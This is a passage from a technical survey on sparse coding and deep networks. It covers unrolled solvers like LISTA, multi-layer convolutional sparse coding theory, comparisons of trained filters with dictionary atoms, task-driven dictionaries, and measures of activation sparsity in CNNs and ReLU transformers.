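| 4 | (0.3, 0) | (1, 0.18) | (0.7, 0) |

An ordinary layer stops after the first pass, which wrongly activates c because c overlaps with a. The code (0.7, 0.3) rebuilds (0.88, 0.24) instead of (1, 0). The residual therefore has an inner product of −0.12 with c, which brings c below the threshold on the second pass. The coefficient of a is then too low, because c had accounted for part of the signal, and the third pass corrects it. Further passes change nothing. The final coefficient of a is 0.7 rather than 1 because the lasso shrinks it.

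With γ = 1, the expression inside the ReLU equals Dᵀy − (DᵀD − I)x − λ, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix DᵀD − I contains the overlaps between different atoms, so each active unit lowers the others in proportion to its own activation and their overlap. This is called explaining away. *Reframing Neural Networks* (Murdock, Cazenavette and Lucey, 2021) illustrates it with an image for which a feed-forward layer activates many more units than the iterative solution does.

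For orthogonal atoms, DᵀD − I is zero, so the current code drops out of the formula. One pass is then enough, because every later pass gives the same result.

In simple cases a higher threshold can replace the extra passes. Any λ of at least 0.6 and below 1 sets c to zero on the first pass and keeps a, but reduces a's activation to 0.4 or less. This can fail when a signal contains both strong and weak atoms. Let f be a third atom, orthogonal to a and c, and let the signal be a + 0.1f. Its inner products with a, c and f are 1, 0.6 and 0.1, so no common threshold can keep f and remove c. A larger bias for c alone would help only up to a certain signal strength, since the inner product grows with the signal and the bias does not. The iterative method with λ = 0.05 ends at (0.95, 0, 0.05), keeping a and f and removing c.

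### Convolutional sparse coding

The signal model that matches a convolutional layer is convolutional sparse coding. It describes a signal as a sum of small filters, each placed at a few positions:

y = d₁ ∗ z₁ + d₂ ∗ z₂ + … + dₘ ∗ zₘ

Here ∗ is convolution, and the sparse map zᵢ records where the filter dᵢ occurs and how strongly. This is still y = Dx, where D is the matrix of shifted filters from the first section and x contains all the maps.

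The standard coherence guarantee is nearly useless for this dictionary because it limits the number of non-zero coefficients in the whole signal. *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Learning via Sparse Representations*, a 2018 review by Papyan, Romano and colleagues, gives the example of two filters of length 200, for which the coherence is at least 0.035. A guarantee for basis pursuit with noise then allows only seven non-zero coefficients, however long the signal is.

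The remedy is to count non-zero coefficients locally. A filter of length n can reach a given window of n samples from 2n − 1 positions, so with m filters, (2n − 1)m coefficients affect the window. The theory calls this group a stripe. Basis pursuit is stable under noise if every stripe has fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/3 non-zero coefficients, where μ is the coherence. If the two filters of length 200 have the lowest possible coherence, this allows nine non-zero coefficients in any 399 neighbouring positions, so a signal of a million samples could contain about 22,500.

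The coherence of a convolutional dictionary also depends on how much each filter overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The filter (1, 1, 1)/√3, for example, overlaps by 2/3 with its copy one sample away. This overlap alone reduces the uniqueness guarantee to one non-zero coefficient per stripe. Many networks apply their filters only at every second or third position, a spacing called the stride. Papyan and colleagues note that a larger stride should lower the coherence. With a stride of three, the copies of this filter do not overlap.

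### The multi-layer model and the forward pass

Multi-layer convolutional sparse coding (ML-CSC) treats the code itself as a signal with a sparse code of its own:

y = D₁x₁, x₁ = D₂x₂, …, x_{K−1} = D_K x_K

Each of the codes x₁ to x_K must be locally sparse. Substituting x₁ = D₂x₂ into y = D₁x₁ gives y = D₁D₂x₂, so the signal y is a combination of the columns of D₁D₂. Papyan and colleagues call these columns molecules, and each one combines several first-layer atoms.

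Their review illustrates the model with three layers learned from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The 32 filters of the first layer look like edges and blobs, the 128 molecules of the second like longer curved strokes, and the 1,024 of the third like large parts of digits. One sample digit can be built from 209 atoms at the first layer, 47 at the second or 10 at the third. A dictionary learning algorithm produced these filters, though, so they don't show what a network learns when trained to classify digits.

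The simplest way to estimate the codes is to threshold one layer after another:

x̂₁ = ReLU(D₁ᵀy − λ₁), x̂₂ = ReLU(D₂ᵀx̂₁ − λ₂), and so on

This is the forward pass of a convolutional network, which computes an output from an input. The model builds the signal starting from the deepest code, and the network estimates the codes from the signal in the opposite order. The same equations apply to fully connected layers, where every filter spans the whole input.

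Papyan and colleagues prove that layered thresholding finds the correct non-zero positions in every layer if the signal follows the model, the thresholds suit it and the codes are sparse enough. For a first layer without noise, the condition is

k < (1 + r/μ)/2

where k is the number of non-zero coefficients in the fullest stripe and r is the smallest non-zero coefficient divided by the largest, both in absolute value. At a coherence of 0.035, the limit is 14 if all coefficients are equal, but only 1 if the smallest is a tenth of the largest. This is the problem that the signal a + 0.1f showed. In later layers, the errors from earlier ones tighten the condition further.

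The theorem also limits how far the activations, which serve as estimated codes, can be from the true codes that generated the signal. This is stronger than ordinary stability, which means only that a small change to the input has a bounded effect on the output. Any network of convolutions and ReLUs is stable in that sense, whatever its activations represent. However, the proof uses a two-sided threshold that also keeps large negative values, so the theorem does not apply directly to a standard ReLU network.

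Layered basis pursuit, which solves the full lasso problem in each layer, removes the dependence on r. Without noise, it recovers every code exactly as long as each layer satisfies k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. With noise, the condition becomes k < (1 + 1/μ)/3, and each layer multiplies the error bound by 7.5 and by the square root of the largest number of non-zero coefficients in a patch. If that number is four in every layer, the bound after three layers is 3,375 times the noise in the input. Papyan and colleagues attribute this growth to solving the layers one at a time, and they cite later work that avoids it.

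### Unrolled networks

A solver that runs for a fixed number of rounds is a deep network with one layer per round. Writing it this way is called unrolling. In the review's example, 10 dictionaries with 50 rounds each give 500 layers, but the 50 layers for each dictionary share their weights. Ba therefore measures depth by the number of distinct transformations a network has to learn, here 10.

In 2010, Gregor and LeCun went further and trained the solver. Their method, the learned iterative soft thresholding algorithm (LISTA), starts from the same update in a rearranged form. With non-negative codes it is

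x ← ReLU(Ay + Bx − θ)

The original solver has A = γDᵀ, B = I − γDᵀD and θ = γλ. LISTA instead learns A, B and θ from examples so that it comes close to the lasso code in a few rounds, far fewer than the original solver needs. Tolooshams and Ba (2021), in *Stable and Interpretable Unrolled Dictionary Learning*, survey the theory that followed. Moreau and Bruna traced the speedup to a factorisation of the dictionary's Gram matrix, and Chen and colleagues proved that an unrolled network can converge linearly, meaning the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor per layer.

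Once A is free, a filter need not equal the atom it detects. For the atoms a and c, take the filters (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). The first has an inner product of 1 with a and 0 with c, and the second has 0 with a and 1 with c. With a bias of −0.3, one pass on the signal a gives (0.7, 0), which previously took three passes. These filters are more sensitive to noise than the atoms, because both have length 1.25 rather than 1. With more atoms than dimensions, no set of filters can cancel every overlap, but training can still find a good compromise.

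If a layer performs sparse coding in one pass, its best filters may differ from the dictionary's atoms when the atoms overlap. This makes it harder to read a dictionary directly from a network's filters. In a transformer's MLP layers, each neuron has separate input and output vectors, so one can act as the filter and the other as the atom. But the layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of reconstructing its input, so the output vectors need not be a dictionary for the input.

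Unrolling can also learn the dictionary. Tolooshams and Ba attach a decoder that multiplies the final code by D, then adjust D by gradient descent, the usual way to train a network. They prove that D approaches the true dictionary if sparse codes generated the data, the true atoms have low coherence, and training starts close to the true dictionary. The lasso's shrinkage biases the codes and therefore the learned atoms, but lowering λ from one layer to the next removes this bias. These results show that ordinary network training can amount to dictionary learning, but only for a network based on sparse coding and data that follow the sparse coding model.

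### Feed-forward networks and iterative inference

Murdock and colleagues tested how much a standard network loses by using a single forward pass. They built recurrent versions of three kinds of image classifier: plain chains of layers, residual networks (ResNets) and densely connected networks (DenseNets). ResNets and DenseNets have skip connections, which carry the output of a layer past the next one. The recurrent versions infer the codes of all layers together, repeatedly adjusting each code to fit its neighbours better while keeping it sparse. Information therefore also flows from later layers to earlier ones.

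After a few iterations, the recurrent networks classified new images about as accurately as their feed-forward counterparts. They resisted adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause a wrong answer, much better. ResNets became more robust within a few iterations, while chains improved only after a certain number of iterations.

Murdock and colleagues take the similar accuracy as support for analysing feed-forward networks as approximate sparse coders. This is weak evidence, because each network learned its own weights and similar accuracy does not show that their activations agree. The result is equally consistent with the view that classification does not need accurate codes. The robustness result is more informative, since explaining away should remove activations that arise only from overlap. But the recurrent networks have feedback and do more computation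 per image, so the comparison does not isolate explaining away as the cause.

### Where trained networks depart from the model

The largest difference is the training objective. Dictionary learning penalises the error in rebuilding the signal, while a classifier's training penalises wrong labels. Papyan and colleagues define a combined problem, in which the dictionaries must give each signal sparse codes and the deepest code must predict the label. They show that replacing exact sparse coding with layered thresholding turns this problem into ordinary network training. But the replacement also removes the requirement that the codes rebuild the signal. For example, a single filter, (1, 0), is enough to decide whether the first of two numbers is positive, but no code for that filter can recover the second number.

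Ordinary training for classification also has no term that keeps filters from overlapping, and even ideal filters would leave little room. Murdock and colleagues give a lower bound for the coherence of m filters of f × f pixels on an image or map with p channels:

μ ≥ √((m/p − 1)/(m(2f − 1)² − 1))

A first layer with 64 filters of 3 × 3 pixels, applied at every position of a three-channel colour image, has a coherence of at least 0.113. The codes are therefore certain to be unique only if each stripe of 1,600 coefficients has at most four nonzero values. The limit is looser for a later layer that goes from 64 to 128 channels, where it is at most 28 out of 3,200. If the number of channels stays the same, the lower bound on coherence is zero and the filters could in principle be orthogonal. Real filters need not reach these bounds. Murdock and colleagues write that the theory does not apply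 to the models people typically use, which often generalise well "despite relatively high mutual coherence and low sparsity".

The multi-layer model also needs very sparse dictionaries, because every code has to be sparse and each shallower code is a mixture of atoms from the next dictionary. If the deepest code has two non-zero coefficients and every atom has five non-zero entries, the next code up can have 10 non-zero coefficients and the one above it 50. *Convolutional Dictionary Learning in Hierarchical Networks* (Zazo, Tolooshams and Ba, 2019) reports that an existing version of ML-CSC needs many channels and dictionaries in which more than 99% of the entries are zero, and that the model cannot be arbitrarily deep. To test their theorems, Papyan and colleagues constructed artificial signals that meet the conditions, using only one filter per layer.

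The theory also does not cover several common components. The 2018 review lists pooling, which summarises neighbouring activations, and batch normalisation, which rescales them. Murdock and colleagues exclude the attention layers of transformers, because attention makes the connections between positions depend on the input.

### How defenders answer

Papyan and colleagues accept much of this. In the review they call their analysis too pessimistic because it relies on coherence and covers the worst possible signal and noise. They point to much milder conditions for classical sparse coding when the noise is random. This is a fair defence of the theory's numerical limits, since the previous section showed how far coherence can understate what a dictionary allows. But the objection about the training objective would stand even if every limit were looser.

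If labels depend on the sparse codes in a linearly separable way, better estimates of the codes should lead to better classification. Zazo and colleagues ran a small test of this idea. In their model, each layer splits its signal into a smooth part and a sparse part and passes only the smooth part to the next layer, so the sparsity requirement doesn't limit the depth. They learned the filters without labels, by minimising reconstruction error on MNIST, and then trained a linear classifier on the resulting codes.

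| Model | Accuracy on test digits | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 97.47% | 800 |
| Three layers with shared filters | 98.11% | 800 |
| Three-layer ML-CSC | 98.85% | 1,664,800, mostly zero |

Codes learned only for reconstruction can be good enough to classify digits. But MNIST is an easy dataset, and the experiment does not show whether a network trained on labels would find similar codes.

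Another answer to the one-pass objection is that each layer of a deep network acts as one of the missing iterations. Papyan and colleagues note that the unrolled solver resembles a ResNet because it needs skip connections to compute the residual, but they describe the match as inexact. An unrolled solver reuses one dictionary over many layers, whereas the layers of a standard ResNet have separate weights. LISTA makes this difference less serious because it also learns its matrices instead of using the solver's fixed ones, but it is still trained to output the sparse code.

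*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) broadens the claim by interpreting ResNets, convolutional networks and transformers as unrolled algorithms that compress their input step by step. The algorithms' objective is a shorter description of the data, and sparse coding is only one way to achieve it. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues also use the theory to design new networks, including a transformer called CRATE.

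The broader claim covers more architectures but is harder to test, because many objectives can lead to similar layers. The 2018 review quotes the computer scientist Ron Kimmel, who compared the search for a theory of deep learning to a magic mirror in which every researcher sees himself. Deriving a layer from an optimisation step shows what the layer could compute with suitable weights, but not whether training a standard network finds such weights. In a network like CRATE, the layers are derived from an objective chosen in advance, so researchers can measure whether each trained layer improves that objective.

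## Do trained filters resemble the atoms that classical methods learn?

Trained filters in the first layer of an image network often resemble the atoms that classical methods learn. Sparse coding and classifier training both tend to produce small edge detectors from natural images, which suggests that both methods respond to the same structure in the images. The resemblance is weak evidence that the networks perform sparse coding, because similar filters can produce very different activations.

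### Atoms learned from natural images

Simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals have three known properties. They are localised (each responds to a small region), oriented (each prefers edges at a certain angle) and bandpass (each prefers detail of a certain scale). Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether the search for a sparse code is enough to produce filters with all three. They described each image patch y as a sum of atoms Dx and minimised

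‖y − Dx‖² + λ(S(x₁/σ) + … + S(xₙ/σ))

where σ is a scaling constant and S is a penalty that grows with the size of a coefficient. They tried three penalties, including the absolute value used in the lasso, and got similar atoms each time.

Olshausen and Field trained on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery. They first whitened the photographs, evening out the variance across spatial frequencies, so that coarse patterns, which carry most of the variance, would not dominate the error. The 192 atoms started at random values. The algorithm found the best code for each patch and adjusted the atoms after every 100 patches. The atoms settled after about 400,000 patches.

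Nearly all the atoms became localised, oriented and bandpass. On average, they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells. They also gave a sparser code than random atoms did, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the images' variance. The dictionary had 192 atoms for 256 pixels, so it was not overcomplete by pixel count. Olshausen and Field later studied the overcomplete case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

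Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance, instead produces waves that extend over the whole patch. Olshausen and Field point out that PCA gives components that look the same for images with scrambled phases, which have the same amount of each frequency but no edges. PCA uses only variances and pairwise correlations, which do not reveal edges.

### The first layer of an image classifier

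In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet, a convolutional network, to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. Many of AlexNet's first-layer filters look like Gabor filters, which are striped waves that fade with distance from a centre. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* reports that Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors make up most of the first layer in every vision model examined, although InceptionV1's are messier.

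These are judgements by eye, and they need filters large enough to show a shape. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) note that many successful networks use first-layer filters of only 3 × 3 pixels. Nine pixels are too few to tell a Gabor filter from a simple edge.

### Why different objectives give similar filters

Independent component analysis (ICA) links the two methods. It fits filters to make their responses to whitened data as far from Gaussian as possible. One measure of this is excess kurtosis, which for a response s with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of s⁴ minus 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian and 7 for a response that is 0 nine times out of ten and otherwise √10 or −√10 with equal probability. A sparse response is therefore strongly non-Gaussian, and on natural images ICA learns filters much like those of sparse coding.

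Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, tracked the excess kurtosis of first-layer responses while three networks trained on ImageNet. The kurtosis started near zero and rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. In AlexNet, Gabor shapes appeared at the same time. This timing suggests that classifier training, like ICA, picks up the non-Gaussian structure of images, but it does not show that one change caused the other.

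Experiments with artificial data can separate the effects of non-Gaussian structure from those of sparsity. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained networks to distinguish two classes of input that differ in how far correlations extend between entries. They found that higher-order statistics, beyond pairwise correlations, can produce localised filters. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, then derived equations for how a single ReLU unit learns this task. Training had no sparsity penalty, yet the filter became localised for some non-Gaussian inputs and stayed spread out for Gaussian ones.

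The inputs that favoured localisation most had entries of only 1 and −1. These inputs are the opposite of sparse, with an excess kurtosis of −2, and some inputs with strongly positive kurtosis gave no localised filter. In this simplified setting, then, localised filters come from how a nonlinear unit learns from certain non-Gaussian data, and they are not a sign of sparse coding.

Chowers and Weiss measured how strongly a first layer as a whole responds to each spatial frequency. These profiles had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 across networks trained from different random starting points. Training on random labels gave nearly the same profile as training on the true ones, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. Freezing the first layer at random values barely changed the performance of deep networks, so the learned profile is not necessary for accurate classification.

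Chowers and Weiss attribute the profile to pixel correlations and gradient descent, which together make the first layer approximately whiten its input. Olshausen and Field had whitened their images before training. But replacing the filters with certain mixtures of them (formally, an orthogonal transformation of the set) does not change Chowers and Weiss's measure, and such mixtures need not be localised. Whitening therefore explains which frequencies the filters prefer, but not their Gabor shapes.

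### Where the resemblance ends

The difference in colour is superficial. Olshausen and Field used only the brightness of images, so their atoms could not represent colour. Sparse coding of colour images learns coloured atoms, such as the red and blue lines in the chart study below.

Pairs of opposite filters are a more important difference. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016) found that for each first-layer filter in AlexNet there is another that is almost its negative. A sparse code with signed coefficients needs only one of the two, but a ReLU layer needs both to keep the whole response, as *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) explains:

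⟨d, y⟩ = ReLU(⟨d, y⟩) − ReLU(⟨−d, y⟩)

An exact pair of opposite filters has a coherence of 1, so the standard guarantee fails even for a single active atom. This failure overstates the problem for non-negative codes, because adding the same amount to both coefficients leaves the signal unchanged but increases the L1 norm. The lasso therefore uses only one atom of the pair. The pairing also weakens in deeper layers.

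Only first-layer filters can be compared directly with classical atoms, because the weights of later filters cannot be displayed as pictures. The visual evidence for a resemblance is therefore limited to the first layer of one kind of network.

### Similar filters with different activations

*The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* compares a sparse coding model with a convolutional autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. Both used the same 1,000 charts, such as line and bar graphs. The sparse coding model used an iterative solver with explaining away. Each model had 128 filters of 16 × 16 pixels, applied every four pixels to a 128 × 128 colour image, so it represented 49,152 input values with 131,072 activations.

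The autoencoder learned no recognisable filters until the experimenters added noise to its inputs. With moderate noise, it learned edge detectors and line segments, but its activations remained dense. On one sample patch, all 128 of its filters were active, compared with five sparse coding atoms. Across the dataset, about 4% of the sparse coding atoms were active on a typical image. The average cross-correlation between activation maps was about 14 times higher for the autoencoder (420.80) than for sparse coding (29.54).

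These two results are not independent. The cross-correlations depend on the size of the activations as well as on how often units are active together, and unlike correlation coefficients, they can exceed 1. Two units that are each active 4% of the time, independently of each other, are both active only 0.16% of the time. Sparse activity alone can therefore produce much of the drop, and the model's training objective explicitly rewards sparse activity.

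The study shows that recognisable filters do not guarantee selective activations, but it supports few broader conclusions. Charts consist mostly of lines, text and empty space, so they suit sparse coding better than photographs do. The autoencoder learned to reconstruct images rather than classify them, and it had no sparsity penalty. The claim that the sparse dictionary is more interpretable is based on these statistics and selected examples, and the study did not test whether people understood the model better.

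### Does a sparse code help a classifier?

Rigamonti, Brown and Lepetit, in *Are Sparse Representations Really Relevant for Image Classification?*, tested whether sparse codes help classification. Rigamonti, Lepetit and colleagues extended this work in *On the Relevance of Sparsity for Image Classification* (2014). They used convolutional sparse coding to learn 49 filters on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They then computed the filters' activations both by plain convolution and by solving the lasso, and passed each set through the same later steps to a classifier.

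Plain convolution did as well as the lasso with a weak penalty, and a strong penalty reduced accuracy sharply. Sparsity helped only with heavy Gaussian noise, where it raised accuracy from 60.3% to 63.5%. With a random line drawn across each image instead, sparsity lowered accuracy from 48.5% to 47.0%.

Sparsity was more useful for learning the filters. The learned filters beat random ones even with plain convolution, but much of their advantage may come from whitening. A standard set of hand-designed filters reached 66.2% accuracy on whitened images, close to the learned filters' 67.2%, and scored more than ten points lower without whitening.

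An earlier study by Coates and Ng found that sparse codes do help. Rigamonti and colleagues traced the disagreement to redundancy, meaning correlated activations. Coates and Ng cut each image into overlapping patches of 6 × 6 pixels, one pixel apart, so neighbouring patches share 30 of their 36 pixels. Rigamonti and colleagues reran this method on grey-scale images with 900 filters, using soft thresholding to make the activations sparse.

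| Patches | Accuracy without threshold | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 70.08% | 74.65% |
| Separate | 46.90% | 40.12% |

Thresholding helped when patches overlapped and hurt when they did not. But redundancy does not fully explain the benefit of a sparse code, which also depends on the number of filters and the amount of training data. With only 25 larger filters, thresholding did not help even on overlapping patches. With only 500 training images per class, it helped on non-overlapping patches too, raising accuracy from 32.5% to 35.8%.

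These experiments used one layer of filters and measured only accuracy. They help explain how classifiers can have filters that resemble sparse coding atoms without computing sparse codes, but they do not test whether a sparse code is easier to interpret.

### Dictionaries tuned to a task

Task-driven dictionary learning falls between the two traditions. It computes sparse codes as classical methods do, but it chooses the atoms to predict a label. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2010), in *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning*, define the code x*(y, D) of a signal y as the x that minimises

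½‖y − Dx‖² + λ₁(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|) + ½λ₂‖x‖²

The code is computed with the elastic net, which is the lasso with an extra squared penalty. A classifier with weights W predicts the label from the code. Training chooses the dictionary D and W together to minimise the average prediction loss plus a penalty on large weights. Reconstruction error is used only to compute the code.

Suppose, for example, that signals have two entries. The first varies widely but is irrelevant to the label. The second varies less, and its sign determines the label. If the dictionary has only one atom, the best atom for reconstruction is close to (1, 0), which is useless for predicting the label. A task-driven method can learn (0, 1) instead.

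Training D by gradient descent requires knowing how the code changes when an atom changes. The code is not differentiable where the set of active atoms changes, but Mairal and colleagues prove that the average loss is differentiable if λ₂ is positive and the data and loss meet certain smoothness conditions. Each training step computes the codes of a few examples, passes the prediction error back through the active atoms only, updates D and W, and then shortens any atom longer than 1. The problem has many local solutions, so training starts from a dictionary learned for reconstruction.

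On the MNIST digits, tuning the atoms to the labels greatly reduced the share of test digits misclassified.

| Atoms per dictionary | Learned for reconstruction | Tuned to labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.27% | 0.96% |
| 300 | 2.36% | 0.54% |

Dictionaries of 50 atoms trained with labels classified digits better than dictionaries of 300 atoms trained without them. The method learned a separate dictionary for each digit, and even those with 300 atoms were not overcomplete, since each image has 784 pixels. Mairal and colleagues note that classification has not been found to need overcomplete dictionaries, because the code only has to preserve what distinguishes the classes. The gain from labels depends on the task. For small patches of paintings, labels raised the share correctly classified as authentic or imitation only from 51.9% to 54.0%.

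The digit results show that the best atoms for reconstruction can be far from the best for classification, even when the code is computed in the same way. A classifier's filters are therefore likely to differ from classical atoms when the labels depend on details that contribute little to reconstruction. Mairal and colleagues also describe a version that minimises a weighted average of the prediction loss and the reconstruction cost, so changing the weights can gradually shift the emphasis from one objective to the other.

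Task-driven dictionaries share their objective with convolutional classifiers and their way of computing codes with sparse coding:

| Method | Training objective | How it computes a code | Constraints on atoms | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SVD | Low reconstruction error with at most k atoms per signal | Greedy pursuit, such as OMP | Length 1 | Atom updates never increase the error; OMP finds the sparsest code if coherence is low enough; the dictionary may not be the best |
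| Sparse coding | Low reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty | Iterative minimisation | Controlled length | With an L1 penalty, the solver finds the best code for a given dictionary; the dictionary may not be the best |
| Convolutional classifier | Low prediction loss | One forward pass | Small window, same weights at every position | None for ordinary training; layered thresholding finds the right atoms only under strict conditions |
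| Task-driven dictionary | Low prediction loss from sparse codes | Lasso or elastic net solver | Length at most 1 | The average loss is differentiable if λ₂ > 0 and smoothness conditions hold; the dictionary may not be the best |

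## How is sparsity measured, and how sparse are trained networks?

K-SVD limits every code to k atoms, which fixes the sparsity in advance. Ordinary network training sets no such limit, so researchers have to measure sparsity. It depends heavily on the activation function. In the ReLU transformers measured so far, roughly 3% to 18% of MLP neurons are active on a typical input. Most current language models use smoother functions, which almost never output an exact zero. Researchers can still set about half of these models' MLP activations to zero, and sometimes three quarters, with little effect on accuracy.

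### Measures of sparsity

The L0 count is the number of non-zero entries in a vector. Dividing it by the vector's length N gives the fraction of active units. In both measures, a tiny activation counts as much as a large one, whereas other common measures take the size of entries into account. In the table, c₁ to c_N are the absolute values of the entries, L1 is their sum, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the Gini index, these absolute values are sorted from smallest to largest.

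| Measure | Formula | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 count | number of non-zero entries | 2 | 4 |
| Fraction active | L0/N | 0.5 | 1 |
| L1/L2 ratio | L1/L2 | 1.265 | 1.327 |
| Hoyer | (√N − L1/L2)/(√N − 1) | 0.735 | 0.673 |
| Gini | 1 − 2 Σₖ (cₖ/L1)(N − k + ½)/N | 0.625 | 0.571 |
| Kurtosis | Σcₖ⁴/(Σcₖ²)² | 0.820 | 0.817 |
| Treves–Rolls | a = (Σcₖ/N)²/(Σcₖ²/N) | 0.400 | 0.440 |

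The two vectors differ only in two tiny activations, which double the L0 count but lower Hoyer's measure by less than a tenth. One remedy is to count only the entries above a threshold, but the count then depends on the threshold chosen. A threshold of 0.2 gives a count of 2 for both vectors, while 0.05 gives counts of 2 and 4.

The first three measures and Treves–Rolls fall as a vector gets sparser, and the others rise. Neuroscientists often convert the Treves–Rolls measure, a, to S = (1 − a)/(1 − 1/N), which is 0 when all units respond equally and 1 when only one responds. For the two vectors, S is 0.800 and 0.747.

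L1/L2, Hoyer's measure and the Treves–Rolls measure S can all be calculated from r, the square of L1/L2, and the number of entries, N. If k entries are equal and the rest are zero, r is k, so r acts as an effective number of active units. Hoyer's measure is (√N − √r)/(√N − 1), and S is (N − r)/(N − 1). All three measures therefore rank vectors with the same N in the same order of sparsity, but their values can be very different. If 3% of 3,072 units are equally active and the rest are inactive, S is 0.97 and Hoyer's measure is 0.84.

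### Which measures behave sensibly

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tests fifteen measures against six criteria. Four of the criteria come from economics, where they describe how a measure of wealth inequality should behave.

| Criterion | Change to the vector | Sparsity should | Measures that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move part of a larger entry to a smaller one | fall | L0, kurtosis |
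| Scaling | Multiply all entries by a positive number | stay the same | none of those above |
| Rising tide | Add the same positive number to all entries | fall | L0 |
| Cloning | Append a copy of the vector | stay the same | L0, L1/L2, Hoyer, kurtosis |
| Bill Gates | Keep increasing one entry | rise | L0 |
| Babies | Append a zero | rise | L1/L2, kurtosis |

For L0, Hurley and Rickard count the zeros. Using the fraction of zeros instead satisfies their cloning criterion but fixes none of the measure's other failures. Their table also lists L1/L2 as failing the rising tide criterion. This must be a mistake, because Hoyer's measure passes, and the two measures always agree on which of two vectors with the same number of entries is sparser. For example, adding 0.5 to each entry of (1, 3, 5) raises L1/L2 from 1.52 to 1.57, as the criterion requires.

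Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index passes all six criteria. Hoyer's measure fails only cloning, which matters when comparing layers of different widths. Its value is 0.735 for (3, 1, 0, 0) but drops to 0.569 when a copy of the vector is appended. The Treves–Rolls measure was not among the fifteen, but 1 − a also passes all six criteria. It passes cloning because copying a vector changes neither the average of its entries nor the average of their squares, but the rescaled S fails that criterion.

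Kurtosis depends too much on the largest entries. In the vector (0.3, 1, 2), moving 0.01 from the second entry to the first makes the entries more even, but kurtosis rises slightly. Kurtosis is also insensitive over most of its range. With k equal active units it is 1/k, so halving the active units from 100 to 50 raises it only from 0.01 to 0.02.

These criteria do not settle which measure to use for interpretability. L0 counts the active units that an explanation has to mention, and the Gini index does not provide this count. However, it is difficult to decide which tiny activations to ignore when computing L0.

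### Few units per input or few inputs per unit

A layer's activations on many inputs form a table with one row per input and one column per unit. Zennaro and Chen (2018), in *Towards understanding sparse filtering*, distinguish two kinds of sparsity in this table. Population sparsity means that each row has few active entries, so a few units represent each input. Lifetime sparsity means that each column has few active entries, so each unit responds to few inputs.

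Four units and four inputs are enough to separate the two. Each group of digits below shows which units fire on an input.

| Layer | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |
| B | 1111 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| C | 1000 | 0100 | 0010 | 0001 |

In layer A, one unit fires on each input, but it is always the same unit, so its activity carries no information about the input. In layer B, each unit fires on only one input, but all four fire on the same one. Layer C has both kinds of sparsity. Exactly a quarter of the entries are active in each layer, so measuring the average fraction of active units would not distinguish them. Zennaro and Chen describe a third property, high dispersal, which requires all units to have about the same total activation. Layer A lacks this property because only one of its units ever fires.

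A network can have sparse weights without sparse activations, and the reverse. A layer that copies four positive numbers needs only one non-zero weight per unit, yet all its units are active. A layer with no zero weights can have almost no active units if its biases are negative enough. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes transformers trained with the vast majority of their weights at zero, which limits how many connections a researcher has to trace but does not by itself limit how many neurons are active.

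### Image networks

*Hierarchical Sparse Coding of Objects in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports S for every layer of AlexNet and of VGG11, a deeper image classifier. The study averaged each unit's activation over all images in a category, standardised these averages across 1,000 categories, and rescaled the results to between 0 and 1. The median S across categories was below 0.4 in every layer, and no category's S exceeded 0.6.

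The paper calls this sparse coding, which overstates the sparsity, because a large layer would also have an S of 0.4 if 60% of its units responded equally and the rest not at all. These values also cannot show how many units are silent on a single image, because the activations were averaged over images and rescaled. Averaging gives a non-zero value to a unit that fires on only one image in fifty, and rescaling can raise an activation of zero well above zero.

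Sparseness tended to rise with depth, most steeply at the last convolutional layer. When the experimenters shuffled the trained weights within each layer, sparseness fell with depth instead. It also fell when they removed the ReLUs, so the rise depends on both the learned weights and the nonlinearity.

Categories with sparser responses were also easier to classify, with a correlation of up to 0.69 in AlexNet's second fully connected layer. This correlation does not show that sparsity improves classification, because a visually distinctive category could have both sparser responses and fewer errors. In Rigamonti and colleagues' experiments, forcing activations to be sparse often reduced accuracy.

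### Transformers with ReLU

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) report the clearest early measurements of sparsity in transformers. They counted non-zero MLP activations in T5, a language model, and in ViT, an image model whose usual smooth activation function they replaced with ReLU. In T5-Base, about half of the activations were non-zero before training, as expected with random weights. After training, an average of 2.7% were non-zero, ranging from 1.1% to 12.0% between layers. The average for ViT was 6.3%.

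For T5-Base, 2.7% is about 83 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer. The residual stream has 768 entries, so a code of 83 atoms is short compared with the dimension, but it is too long for the classical guarantee of uniqueness. Even an ideal dictionary of 3,072 atoms in 768 dimensions has a coherence of about 0.031, which guarantees unique codes only up to 16 atoms.

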